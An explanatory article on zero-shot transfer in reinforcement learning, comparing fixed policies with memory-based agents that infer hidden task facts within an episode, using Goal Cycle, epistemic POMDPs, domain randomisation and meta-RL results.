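# Zero-shot transfer through learned adaptation: agents that infer from cues in a new environment, compared with fixed policies

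## What is the difference between a fixed policy and a learned way of adapting?

Zero-shot transfer means performing well in an environment that the agent never met in training, without any further training there. Engineers can train a fixed strategy general enough to work in the new environment, or they can train the agent to work out what the environment demands and change its behaviour accordingly, while its neural network's weights stay the same. The agent may infer those demands from its own successes and failures, or from the behaviour of another agent that already knows the task. Most of the vocabulary for both approaches comes from reinforcement learning.

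### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent (here, a program that acts) interacts in steps with an environment, such as a video game, a simulated building or a real kitchen. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a number, positive for things the designers want more of and negative for things they want less of. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy.

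The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of ingredients: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), a distribution over starting states, a horizon T at which the attempt ends, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything that bears on what happens next, so how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy in this model is a function π(a|s): feed in the state, and out comes a probability for each action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return,

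J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

which is the sum of the rewards rₜ with the later ones shrunk. With γ at 0.993, say, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about half as much as one now.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. Training runs the agent through many attempts and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When training ends, engineers often freeze the weights permanently. They do this because trial and error in the real world is slow and can be dangerous, and anyone who has audited a model for safety would have to repeat the audit after each update, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

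An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but agents usually see only part of it. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function that produces them from the hidden state, and the agent has to act on observations alone. The hidden part can be physical, like the far side of a wall, or a fact about the task, such as which goal currently counts or what a button does. When facts about the task are hidden, two environments that look identical can require different behaviour.

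### Goal Cycle

A small game called Goal Cycle illustrates the problem. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) built it for *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* to study whether agents can learn from other agents around them. It is a 13-by-13 grid with yellow goal tiles and brown obstacles, which are placed at random at the start of every episode. An agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, and only three of its actions matter: turn left, turn right and step forward.

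The goals all look alike, and the agent has to visit them repeatedly in a particular cyclic order. The first goal it enters always gives a reward of +1. After that, each goal entered in the right order gives +1 and each wrong one gives −1.5. Because the agent can start the cycle at any goal, n goals allow (n−1)! different orders, which is two for three goals and six for four.

The screen doesn't show the correct order, but an agent can guess. With three goals, an agent that has earned its first point and then picks one of the other two tiles at random is equally likely to get +1 or −1.5, an average of −0.25. With four goals, only one of the three remaining tiles is right, and the average drops to about −0.67. An agent that could do no better than guess for the whole episode should therefore take its first point and stop. But the result of a guess gives information about the order. With three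 goals, one guess is enough to identify it, because a reward and a penalty each leave just one possible order. With four, a rewarded first guess cuts the six possible orders to two, and a penalised one cuts them to four.

An agent can avoid some penalties by watching the other agents on the grid, which play under the same hidden order. Some of them are experts, meaning that they already play well. The experts aren't told the order either; they find it by testing tiles, but more skilfully. An onlooker can let them make the mistakes and then follow them. Each agent keeps its own reward, so none earns anything by teaching. However, Ndousse and colleagues made competence visible by having an agent's colour shift from red towards blue as it collects rewards and back towards red when it takes a penalty.

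*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), from a DeepMind group, presents a three-dimensional successor called GoalCycle3D. Its rules are slightly different. A wrong goal subtracts 1 from the score, and an order and its reverse both earn reward, so scores from the two games are not directly comparable.

The hidden order resembles what Kirk and colleagues call the context, a parameter that stays fixed within an episode, can change between episodes, and determines which MDP the agent is in. An agent that cannot see the context faces a POMDP, even if it sees everything else.

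### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

A memoryless policy, π(a|oₜ), uses only the current observation, so it gives the same action probabilities whenever it sees the same view. In Goal Cycle, it can step on a wrong tile, lose 1.5 reward, return to a spot with the same view and be as likely as before to make the same mistake.

The other policy takes in the history:

π(a | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

An agent that has learned to adapt has frozen weights, just as a fixed policy does. Its behaviour changes because one of its inputs, the history of what it has observed, keeps growing. Similarly, a pocket calculator has fixed circuits but shows a different total after each number you key in.

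A network does not have to reread its whole past at every step. The Goal Cycle agents have a long short-term memory layer (LSTM), a block of 192 units whose internal values the network updates at each step and carries forward to the next. Ndousse and colleagues froze all 668,555 of the network's weights in their transfer tests, so only the contents of the memory could change inside the agent. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, instead keep a stretch of past inputs and look back over it. A frozen language model's policy also changes as the record of its earlier attempts and their rewards gets longer, as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes.

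Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, put the contrast with ordinary learning into two lines. An agent that adapts by updating its weights computes

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; experience), and then acts by π(a|o) with the new weights θ′

where L measures how badly the current weights do on the new experience, ∇L is its slope and α sets the size of the correction. An agent that adapts in context leaves θ alone and acts by

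π(a | o, C)

where C is whatever record of its experience reaches the network. The second route is cheap. It takes the ordinary forward pass that the network needs anyway to pick an action, with no backward pass to correct the weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in-context improvement for the telltale sign, performance that rises as the record of the task accumulates.

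Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function f that takes in data from an environment and returns a policy. People normally write f by hand, but meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains it on many different tasks. When f is a general function of the history, computed inside a network with memory, f and the policy it returns become a single history-dependent policy. You can read the network as a policy that maps history to an action, or as a learning algorithm that turns experience into better behaviour. Both readings are correct, which is why the same agent appears in the literature as "a fixed network" and as "a learner".

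### Memory is not enough

Memory does not mark the line between a fixed policy and learned adaptation. Beck and colleagues describe a robot cook that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it can't see which cupboard holds the pots or which shelf holds the spices. They use the example to compare meta-RL with plain retraining, but it also applies to memory.

Suppose the robot has no memory. It may have learned that pots tend to be kept in low cupboards, and that helps in any kitchen. But if it opens a cupboard, finds plates and shuts the door, it can't use what it saw to decide where to look next.

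Suppose a robot has a memory but was trained in a single kitchen. The pots were always in the same place, so training could store their location in the weights. The memory may help the robot track things like whether the hob is on, but no reward depended on using it to find out where things are. In a new kitchen, this robot goes straight to where the cupboard was in the old one.

Suppose finally that the makers trained the agent, including its memory, across hundreds of kitchens with different layouts. No single remembered location works in all of them, so training favors searching each kitchen and remembering what turns up. The agent can use that habit in a kitchen it has never seen.

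The robot without memory and the robot from the single kitchen both have fixed policies, in the sense that nothing they encounter in a new kitchen makes them better at working there. The robot from many kitchens has learned adaptation. A fixed policy can still respond to its surroundings and perform well. A memoryless agent in Goal Cycle, for example, could in principle score quite well by following an expert that stays in view. But once the expert is out of sight, the agent has no more information about the order of the goals than it had at the start.

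Learned adaptation also works only for some kinds of variation. The three-goal experts in Goal Cycle work out the order for themselves in three-goal games, but Ndousse and colleagues found that they repeatedly incurred penalties in games with four goals. They had learned to adapt to one kind of variation, so it is safer to specify which kinds an agent can handle when describing it as adaptive.

An agent that uses its memory to adapt can be hard to tell apart from one that ignores it, since both have the same kind of network and both may score decently on a new task. Run and Ding warn that a model given a record of past experience may simply ignore it. Their test is to hold the current observation fixed, swap the record, and see whether the action probabilities change. In Goal Cycle, that would mean the same spot and the same view after two different histories, one in which the expert went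 on to the left-hand tile and one in which it went right. If the agent heads the same way after both, its memory plays no part in the choice, however large the memory is. A change alone proves little, because a network can react to its past in useless ways. The change also has to increase reward on the task that the record describes.

### What "zero-shot" rules out

"Zero-shot" is therefore an awkward label. Researchers use it for at least three different conditions, and an agent can meet one but not another.

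In the social-learning studies, "zero-shot" means that the agent's weights stay fixed in the new environment. Ndousse and colleagues report "zero-shot transfer" for agents that enter a new environment, watch new experts there and adjust within the episode. The DeepMind work on cultural transmission uses the term in the same way, for a network with fixed weights that watches an expert during a test episode and then has to continue after the expert has gone. This usage rules out weight updates but doesn't limit how much the agent can see before its performance counts.

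DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team counts attempts. Its agent, which it presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), plays short tasks in a simulated 3D world. A trial is one attempt at a task, lasting between 10 and 40 seconds, and an episode is one or more trials of the same task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not; the memory goes blank only when the episode ends. Zero-shot performance is the score when the agent gets a single trial at a task held out of training, and any gain from further trials is few-shot adaptation. The team tested up to thirteen trials. An agent on its thirteenth, with its weights frozen throughout, is therefore still "zero-shot" by the social-learning usage and plainly few-shot by this one. (The words themselves are a trap. Beck and colleagues use "trial" for the whole run and "episode" for the single attempt.)

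Other definitions of zero-shot concern what happens before scoring begins. Jeen's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the phrase "zero practice shots" to mean that the agent has to cope within its first episode after deployment. Jeen contrasts this with the typical meta-RL set-up, which gives the agent several episodes in the new environment to adjust. Kirk and colleagues give a formal version, in which a policy is produced from interaction with a set of training contexts alone and then measured by its expected return on a set of test contexts. The agent gets no extra training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand.

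"Zero-shot" has a stricter meaning in a neighbouring problem. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that already knows how its world works and receives a new reward function at test time. It must produce a good policy immediately, with no fine-tuning, planning or "substantial computation". They note that nobody has defined how much is substantial, and offer as a reference point a method whose computation for producing the policy doesn't grow with the number of behaviours it has stored. Because the agent is given the task and doesn't have to infer it from cues, such results provide little evidence for or against learned adaptation.

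It may seem like cheating for an agent to learn during a zero-shot test. Under the definition that Kirk and colleagues give, it isn't, and they say so explicitly. The policy they ask for takes the entire history of the episode as its input, so responding to what has happened so far is part of what the policy is. The restrictions fall on what reaches the agent before the episode starts. Beck and colleagues' training objective for meta-RL shows where the difference lies. In a simplified form it is

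J(θ) = E[ G_K + G_(K+1) + … + G_H ]

where G_k is the return on attempt k, counting from zero, the expectation runs over tasks, and K is the number of practice attempts whose results don't count. Setting K above zero gives the agent a free rehearsal. Setting it to zero means that every reward and every penalty counts from the first step.

The reward an agent loses while adapting therefore counts against its own return. In Goal Cycle, each wrong guess subtracts 1.5 from the same total that knowing the order later adds to. Even a perfect player on its own loses more reward identifying the order among four goals than among three. Waiting for an expert to reveal the order avoids the penalties but uses up time in which the agent could have been scoring. Kirk and colleagues measure return within a single episode, so what the agent learns has to make up for the lost reward in that episode, and any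 benefit in the next one doesn't count.

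## When is a fixed policy enough, and when must an agent infer?

Goal Cycle is simple enough that we can calculate whether an agent needs to infer. Assume that the agent's view gives no clue to the order of the goals, and that the game judges each visit against the tile the agent entered just before. With three goals, a blind guess after the first point averages −0.25. An agent without memory earns that average on every later visit however it chooses, because it can't use the result of one visit to choose the next. An agent that always goes clockwise gets +1 a visit in half of its games and −1.5 a visit in the other half, while an agent that tosses a coin gets a mixture in every game. Both average −0.25 a visit. No memoryless policy therefore beats stopping after the first goal.

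An agent with memory pays for the guess once, and every visit after that earns +1. So m further visits bring

−0.25 + (m − 1) = m − 1.25

on average. One extra visit is a loss, two are a gain of 0.75, and ten are a gain of 8.75, where the memoryless guesser would have lost 2.5.

With four goals, the first guess scores −0.67 on average and doesn't settle the order. Averaged over the six possible orders, an agent that remembers everything and picks its guesses well makes 1.5 wrong visits before it knows the order, compared with 0.5 with three goals. Each wrong visit scores 2.5 less than a right one, because it loses 1.5 and doesn't earn 1. The average total reward for m further visits is therefore m − 3.75 when m is at least three, so exploring is worthwhile only if there is time for at least four.

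The size of the penalty matters as much as the time left. If the penalty for a wrong tile is p, a three-goal guess earns (1 − p)/2 on average, which is positive for any p below 1. A memoryless agent can then wander from tile to tile and still earn a positive total reward, though less than an agent that remembers.

An environment can require inference without training agents to infer. The agents that Ndousse and colleagues trained alone, at the full penalty of 1.5, had memory, but every run still ended with an agent that stopped after one goal and never scored above 1. This may be because, until a network has learned to use the result of its guess, each extra visit lowers its score by 0.25 on average, so training pushes it towards stopping before it can find the better strategy.

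### Hidden facts in a fully visible world

The designers of Goal Cycle hid the order on purpose. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent trained on a limited set of tasks also faces partial observability when it meets a new task, even if it can see the entire state.

The main illustration is a guessing game in which the agent sees an image and must name what it shows. The episode ends when the agent answers correctly, and each wrong answer brings a penalty and another guess about the same image. Every image has exactly one correct label, so the game is an ordinary MDP. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, and here that policy names the correct label for each image.

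Training on a finite set of images produces such a policy. It works perfectly on the training images, but when it misclassifies a new image, it repeats the same wrong answer because its input hasn't changed. As a rough example, suppose there are ten labels, each wrong guess adds a penalty of 1, the limit is 100 guesses, and the agent is right on 90% of new images. It averages 0.1 × 100 = 10 penalties per image. A player who ignores the image and picks labels at random does better, needing ten guesses on average and so receiving nine penalties. An agent that crossed off each failed label and moved to its next-best guess would never receive more than nine penalties, and would usually receive none.

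Ghosh (2021), in a blog post also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same failure in mazes that the agent sees in full from above. A policy that has learned to follow its estimate of the shortest path will sometimes walk into a wall in an unfamiliar maze. Because the view hasn't changed, it walks into the wall again and never gets out.

What the agent can't see in these cases is which rule connects images to labels, or pictures of mazes to shortest paths. Many rules fit all the training examples and disagree about the new one. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal object, the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from what the agent doesn't know). Write D for the training tasks and P(M | D) for the probability, given those tasks, that the environment is M. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment M according to P(M |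 D) and keeps it for the whole episode. The agent sees the state but not which M it is in. Proposition 5.1 of the paper is then

E[ J_M(π) | D ] = J_PO(π)

The left side is the return that policy π can expect in the new environment, given what the training tasks revealed, and the right side is its return in the epistemic POMDP. The two are equal almost by definition, because drawing M from P(M | D) reproduces exactly the uncertainty that remains after the training tasks. The policy that generalises best is therefore the one that is optimal in the epistemic POMDP, a consequence that most training methods ignore. Optimal policies in POMDPs usually depend on history and sometimes take actions to gather information.

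Standard training can even remove behaviour that an agent would need in a new environment. Suppose a robot zookeeper has to reach the otters and has learned the quickest route in each of twenty zoos. Every zoo has a map at the gate, but training discourages the robot from reading it, because reading takes time and adds nothing to what the robot already knows. In the twenty-first zoo, the robot ignores the map, although reading it would be the best thing to do.

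According to Ghosh, the problem goes away when every labelling rule that fits the training images gives the same label for a new image. Nothing relevant is then hidden, and the agent can name that label. A policy may therefore need memory for some images and not for others, and the set of images that require memory shrinks as the training set grows.

The proposition has two practical limits. P(M | D) depends on prior assumptions about which environments are plausible, so a policy that is optimal on average over those environments has no guarantee of performing well in one that the assumptions left out. Nobody can compute P(M | D) exactly for interesting problems, either. The group's 2021 method, LEEP, approximates it by resampling the training tasks. LEEP generalised better than PPO, a standard algorithm, on four of the procedurally generated video games in the Procgen benchmark.

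Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, apply this idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on recorded data without interacting with the environment. They fit 100 separate models of the world to the same recordings. The models agree except where data are scarce. Each imagined training run uses a single model throughout, so an agent with memory benefits from inferring which model it is in. In effect, the set of models stands in for P(M | D).

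A game with two slot machines illustrates the effect. The recordings cover only machine 0, which pays out half the time. Most offline methods subtract reward for uncertainty, and if they subtract enough, the agent always plays machine 0, however good machine 1 is. The agent trained on the spread of models tries machine 1 for a while and then commits to the better machine. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent when machine 1 is worse, but clearly more when machine 1 is better. Here the cautious fixed policy is the right choice only if the recordings already contain the best action.

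### When random guessing is good enough

An agent without memory can escape a repeated mistake in one other way, by acting at random. Ghosh mentions randomised guessing as an alternative to elimination, and a small calculation shows how much it helps.

Suppose an agent must guess an image's label until it is right, and the image is a T-shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. An agent that always answers "T-shirt" never finishes in one case out of ten. A fixed random policy, which names label i with the same probability qᵢ at every attempt, takes Σ pᵢ/qᵢ guesses on average, where pᵢ is the probability that label i is right. This is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Here the best such policy answers "T-shirt" three times out of four and "coat" once in four, and averages 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 guesses. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses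 averages 1.1. The random policy therefore takes half a guess more per image, which is good enough for many purposes.

A fixed policy that guesses at random works when a wrong guess does little harm, the agent can try again, and one correct guess completes the task. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that learns from its guesses does better. Suppose an agent faces ten two-way forks in a row, and any wrong turn sends it back to the start. Choosing at random, it needs 1,024 runs on average. If it remembers which turns failed, it needs six on average and never more than eleven. In Goal Cycle, random guessing gains nothing, because a correct visit doesn't end the game and the agent has to guess again on the next one.

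### Same place, opposite actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that some situations require memory. Their theorem applies to two environments that share a state, s†, under two conditions. First, in each environment, every near-optimal policy reaches s† with probability at least ρ. Second, no action at s† is good in both environments, and in each environment every good action there is worth at least g more than every other action.

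The agent's memory is some function of its history, and its choice depends only on that memory and on its current goal, which it can see. Suppose that in each environment its expected return falls short of the best possible by no more than ε. The theorem is that if

ε < ½ ρ γᵀ g

where T is the latest step at which s† comes up, then the contents of the agent's memory on reaching s† must follow different probability distributions in the two environments. It also gives a minimum for how different. Total variation distance is a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where each η is ε/(ρ γᵗ g) for the step t at which the agent reaches s† in that environment.

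A bad action at s† loses at least g, discounted by γᵗ, and the agent reaches s† with probability at least ρ. A policy that loses no more than ε overall can therefore choose a bad action at s† with probability at most η. So it takes the actions that suit environment 1 with probability at least 1 − η₁ in environment 1 and at most η₂ in environment 2. Identically distributed memories would give identical action probabilities, so the two memory distributions must differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. If γ = 0.99, g = 1, ε = 0.1 in both environments and the agent always reaches s† after ten steps, each η is about 0.11 and the distributions must differ by at least about 0.78.

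It has long been known that a POMDP agent does well if it tracks how likely each hidden possibility is. Yamin and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, that an agent that does well must be tracking this in some form, whatever its architecture. But the shortfall ε is measured against a player that knows which environment it is in. If the agent reaches s† before it has any evidence of which environment it is in, its memory must be the same in both, and by the theorem no policy can be near-optimal in this strict sense. Some loss is unavoidable while the agent finds out.

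ForkWorld is a small gridworld in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent can see which end it is supposed to reach. The "up" and "down" buttons work normally in half the cases and are swapped in the other half, but the agent isn't told which. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.01 for each step. The agent can discover the setting only by pressing a button at the fork and seeing which way it moves.

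| Agent in ForkWorld | Success rate (mean of 8 runs) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Window of the last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent memory, positions only | 0.75 |
| Recurrent memory, positions and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, told the setting | 1.00 |
| Recurrent memory, told the setting | 0.78 |

The memoryless agent's success rate of 0.19 exaggerates the effect of lacking memory. A policy that always presses the button that would be right under the normal setting succeeds half the time. The memoryless agent did much worse because training gave it contradictory signals at the fork, and it often dithered there or went back into the corridor until time ran out. The theorem predicts only that the agent can't be near-optimal, although Yamin and colleagues write that it predicts this result. The drop from 0.50 to 0.19 is a failure of the training method, deep Q-learning. The recurrent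 agent that was told the setting did no better than the one that had to infer it, so most of the gap between 0.78 and 1.00 also looks like trouble with training, in this case of recurrent networks. With eight runs and standard errors around 0.1, the ranking of the agents with memory means little.

The more convincing evidence comes from inside the networks. The group fitted a simple classifier to each agent's internal values at the fork to predict whether the buttons were swapped. On the first visit it was right 48% of the time for every agent, which is about chance. On later visits, after the agent had gone into an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and exactly 50% for the one without. At the same spot, with the same view, only the agents with memory held information about what had happened when they pressed the button.

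*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies collections of linear systems that no single static linear controller can stabilise. A controller that also uses a short stretch of recent history can stabilise all of them.

A difference between environments is not enough for the theorem to apply. Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. For example, the same steps can be right for two floors that differ in how slippery they are. Even when environments aren't equivalent, one action may be good enough in both, and a memoryless policy can use it.

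### When randomised training leaves little to infer

Whether an agent needs to infer therefore depends on exactly what varies, which is easy to get wrong in robotics. The usual method there is domain randomisation, in which engineers train a policy in a simulator while randomly varying physical parameters, such as friction or the mass of the robot's parts, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of these variations. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen et al. (2021) modelled the simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters. They proved that under mild conditions a policy trained this way can transfer without real-world training data, and their analysis stresses the importance of policies with memory.

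A memoryless policy trained on many variations has to find behaviour that works on average, which may be poor in each one. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which the reward is 1 if the agent's action bit differs from a hidden bit and 0 if they match. If the agent can't observe the hidden bit, every action averages 0.5, and no amount of training improves on that. Biedenkapp concludes that engineers who randomise training have to choose the range of variations carefully, so that the agent doesn't meet directly opposed situations, and often have to widen it in stages. Narrowing the range is an alternative to inference if the designers know where the agent will be used.

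Experiments on less extreme cases also tend to favour giving the agent information about its environment. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, a 2025 robotics study, compared policies that received the physical parameters, or a learned estimate of them, with a policy that received neither. The informed policies had higher returns and success rates both in simulation and on real robots, and their advantage grew as more parameters varied.

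Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that randomising a parameter doesn't guarantee that there is anything left to infer. The parameter may hardly affect what happens next, or the current state may already reveal it. Their example is a hidden wind that pushes an agent across a grid. An agent in the open drifts downwind, so after a while its position alone is good evidence of the wind's direction. An agent against the downwind wall doesn't drift, so the wind makes no difference there.

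They measure what remains with a quantity they call predictive headroom:

H = E[ D_KL( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ] = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

Here θ is the hidden parameter and T_θ gives the true probabilities of the next state s′. T̄ is the best prediction possible without knowing θ, an average of T_θ over the values of θ that are still plausible given the current state s and action a. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse T̄ predicts than T_θ. H is therefore how much learning θ would improve an agent's prediction of the next state when it already knows s and a. H is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and when H = 0, knowing θ does not improve the prediction.

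Smirnov and colleagues ran agents that acted at random in three environments, for 5,000 episodes per setting. Wind is the grid with drift. In Resistance, an action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point whose position and velocity are visible. To find out what happens to the headroom, they compared it with two reference figures calculated as if every value of θ were equally likely in every state.

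| Environment | All states, θ unknown | Visited states, θ unknown | Actual headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind and Attractor, about nine tenths of the difference disappears after accounting for what the state reveals, so they are easier tests of inference than they look. Resistance also has little headroom, but there the reason is that different failure rates produce similar next steps, which keeps all three of its figures low. A model with memory could show almost no advantage in any of these environments, and that would not show whether it can infer.

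To test whether the evidence builds up in the state, they moved the agent to a random place at intervals while keeping θ fixed. In Wind, resetting every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised it from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143, because the velocity still reflected the pull. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they don't fully isolate the effect.

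These figures are for random actions and single-step prediction. The group trained no policies, and a trained agent would visit different states and have a different headroom. The measure also leaves out rewards, which don't vary in its set-up. In Goal Cycle, the order of the goals doesn't affect how anyone moves, so the predictive headroom is zero apart from the agents' changing colours. But an agent has to know the order to score more than one point. Low headroom is therefore a reason to distrust a test of inference only where the hidden parameter acts through the dynamics.

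A more direct check is to compare scores. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls an environment memory-improvable if agents that receive more information about the state outperform otherwise similar agents that receive less. Without such a gap, memory can't raise scores by supplying the missing information.

Ni and colleagues made a related comparison by removing the memory from their offline agent and retuning how much real data it trained on. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on one set of simulated running and hopping robots, and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on another. It fell from 42.2 to 36.4 on three robotic arm tasks, and from 43.2 to 1.3 on four tasks in which an ant-like robot has to find its way through a maze. With the same training method and the same treatment of uncertainty, memory mattered greatly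 in the mazes but little on the running robots.

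## How does training produce an agent that adapts without changing its weights?

The lone agents in Goal Cycle had a memory and useful information to discover, but they learned to stop after one goal. Meta-RL, the standard way to get more use out of a memory, trains an agent on many tasks and scores it on what it does while it is still working out which task it faces.

### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

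1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution, such as a kitchen with its own layout, and clear the agent's memory.
2. Run one or more trials of that task. The world returns to a starting state after each trial, but the memory carries on.
3. Add up the reward from the whole episode, leaving out the first K trials if the designers allow some free practice.
4. Adjust the weights so that whatever led to a high total becomes more likely.

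The next round starts with a new task and an empty memory.

Beck and colleagues describe this as two nested learning processes. The inner loop is the learned algorithm f, which turns the agent's experience of the current task into φ, the settings it acts on next. The outer loop, step 4, adjusts θ, the numbers that define f, to raise the objective J(θ), which is the total from step 3 averaged over the task distribution. For an agent with a memory, θ is the weights and φ is the memory's current contents. When engineers freeze the weights, the outer loop stops, but the inner loop keeps running because it only updates the memory.

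Step 1 clears the memory, so anything the agent carries from one kitchen to the next, such as the fact that ovens are hot, has to be in the weights. The location of the pots differs between kitchens, so it has to go into memory.

### RL²: learning a fast learner slowly

Two groups published the memory version in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and called the method *RL²*, because a slow learning algorithm produces a fast one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind did much the same in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

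At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the last reward. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of a trial. The network needs the reward as an input because the training algorithm, which also uses the reward, stops running once the weights are frozen. An agent that can't see its rewards can't tell a good guess from a bad one. Wang and colleagues tested this on bandits, games in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. When they removed the reward input, performance dropped to chance.

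The agent's incentive to explore comes from adding up reward over the whole episode, without a hand-written exploration rule. An early action therefore gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. In one of Wang and colleagues' games, the agent gets five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1, and the good arm changes from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gives a reward between 0.1 and 1 that identifies the good arm, so a reward of 0.2 means arm 2.

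On the first pull, an ordinary arm pays 1.4 on average and the eleventh pays 0.55, so a player that looks only one step ahead never pulls the eleventh. But pulling it once to identify the good arm, then pulling the good arm four times, earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the good one turns up earns 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm from then on. With one pull left, choosing the eleventh arm would be a loss, so exploring becomes less valuable as the episode runs out.

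The learned procedure also works on material the agent has never seen. Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment with monkeys. In their version, the agent sees the same two pictures up to ten times per episode, in random left-right positions. Choosing one picture always earns +1, and choosing the other always earns −1. The test used pictures that never appeared in training. The agent has to guess the first time, but a successful agent chose the right picture every time after that. Whether training produced a successful agent depended a good deal on chance. Even with the better of two network designs and its best settings, only 43% of runs reached the maximum score.

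Duan and colleagues tested an agent that explored a small maze from a first-person view to find a target, then got a second trial in the same maze. On 1,000 new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first trial and 39.1 in the second. In 9-by-9 mazes, larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. Further trials brought no more improvement, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and the runs varied widely.

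Part of the difficulty is circular. Beck and colleagues note that a robot cook can learn to cook only after it has found the ingredients, but it gets no reward for finding them until it can cook. The lone agents in Goal Cycle may have got stuck in the same way.

### What the memory comes to compute

Suppose the task is to predict a coin's next flip, and every episode brings a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, in any order, the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), so it is 3/5 after heads, tails, heads. A Bayes-optimal player uses Bayes' rule in this way to update the probability of every possible task, then acts to get the highest total reward on average over those tasks. The outer loop with K = 0 maximises the same average, so training should push the network towards Bayes-optimal play.

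*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour, using 14 tasks simple enough for the optimum to be calculated: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per episode. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks with LSTM memories. By the end of training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal player, and runs that had started out differently converged on the same behaviour.

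Two players can behave alike and compute differently, so the group also compared their internal states. They fitted one function to translate the network's memory into the optimal player's tallies and another to do the reverse. The first translation lost almost nothing, since the outputs computed from the translated tallies matched the network's own. The second was less accurate in some tasks, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same tallies but may leave the network in two different states. The match between outputs is stronger evidence than the match between states, which is weak by itself because even some untrained networks showed one.

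All 14 tasks are tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues caution that in harder tasks training may not reach the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent it. The result is still a useful account of what memory-based training optimizes for.

Bayes-optimal play is optimal for the mix of tasks in training, so an agent that learns it can go wrong on tasks outside that mix. The agent has no separate response to unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 paper on meta-learning, describes this as acting in new situations as if the uncertainty were known.

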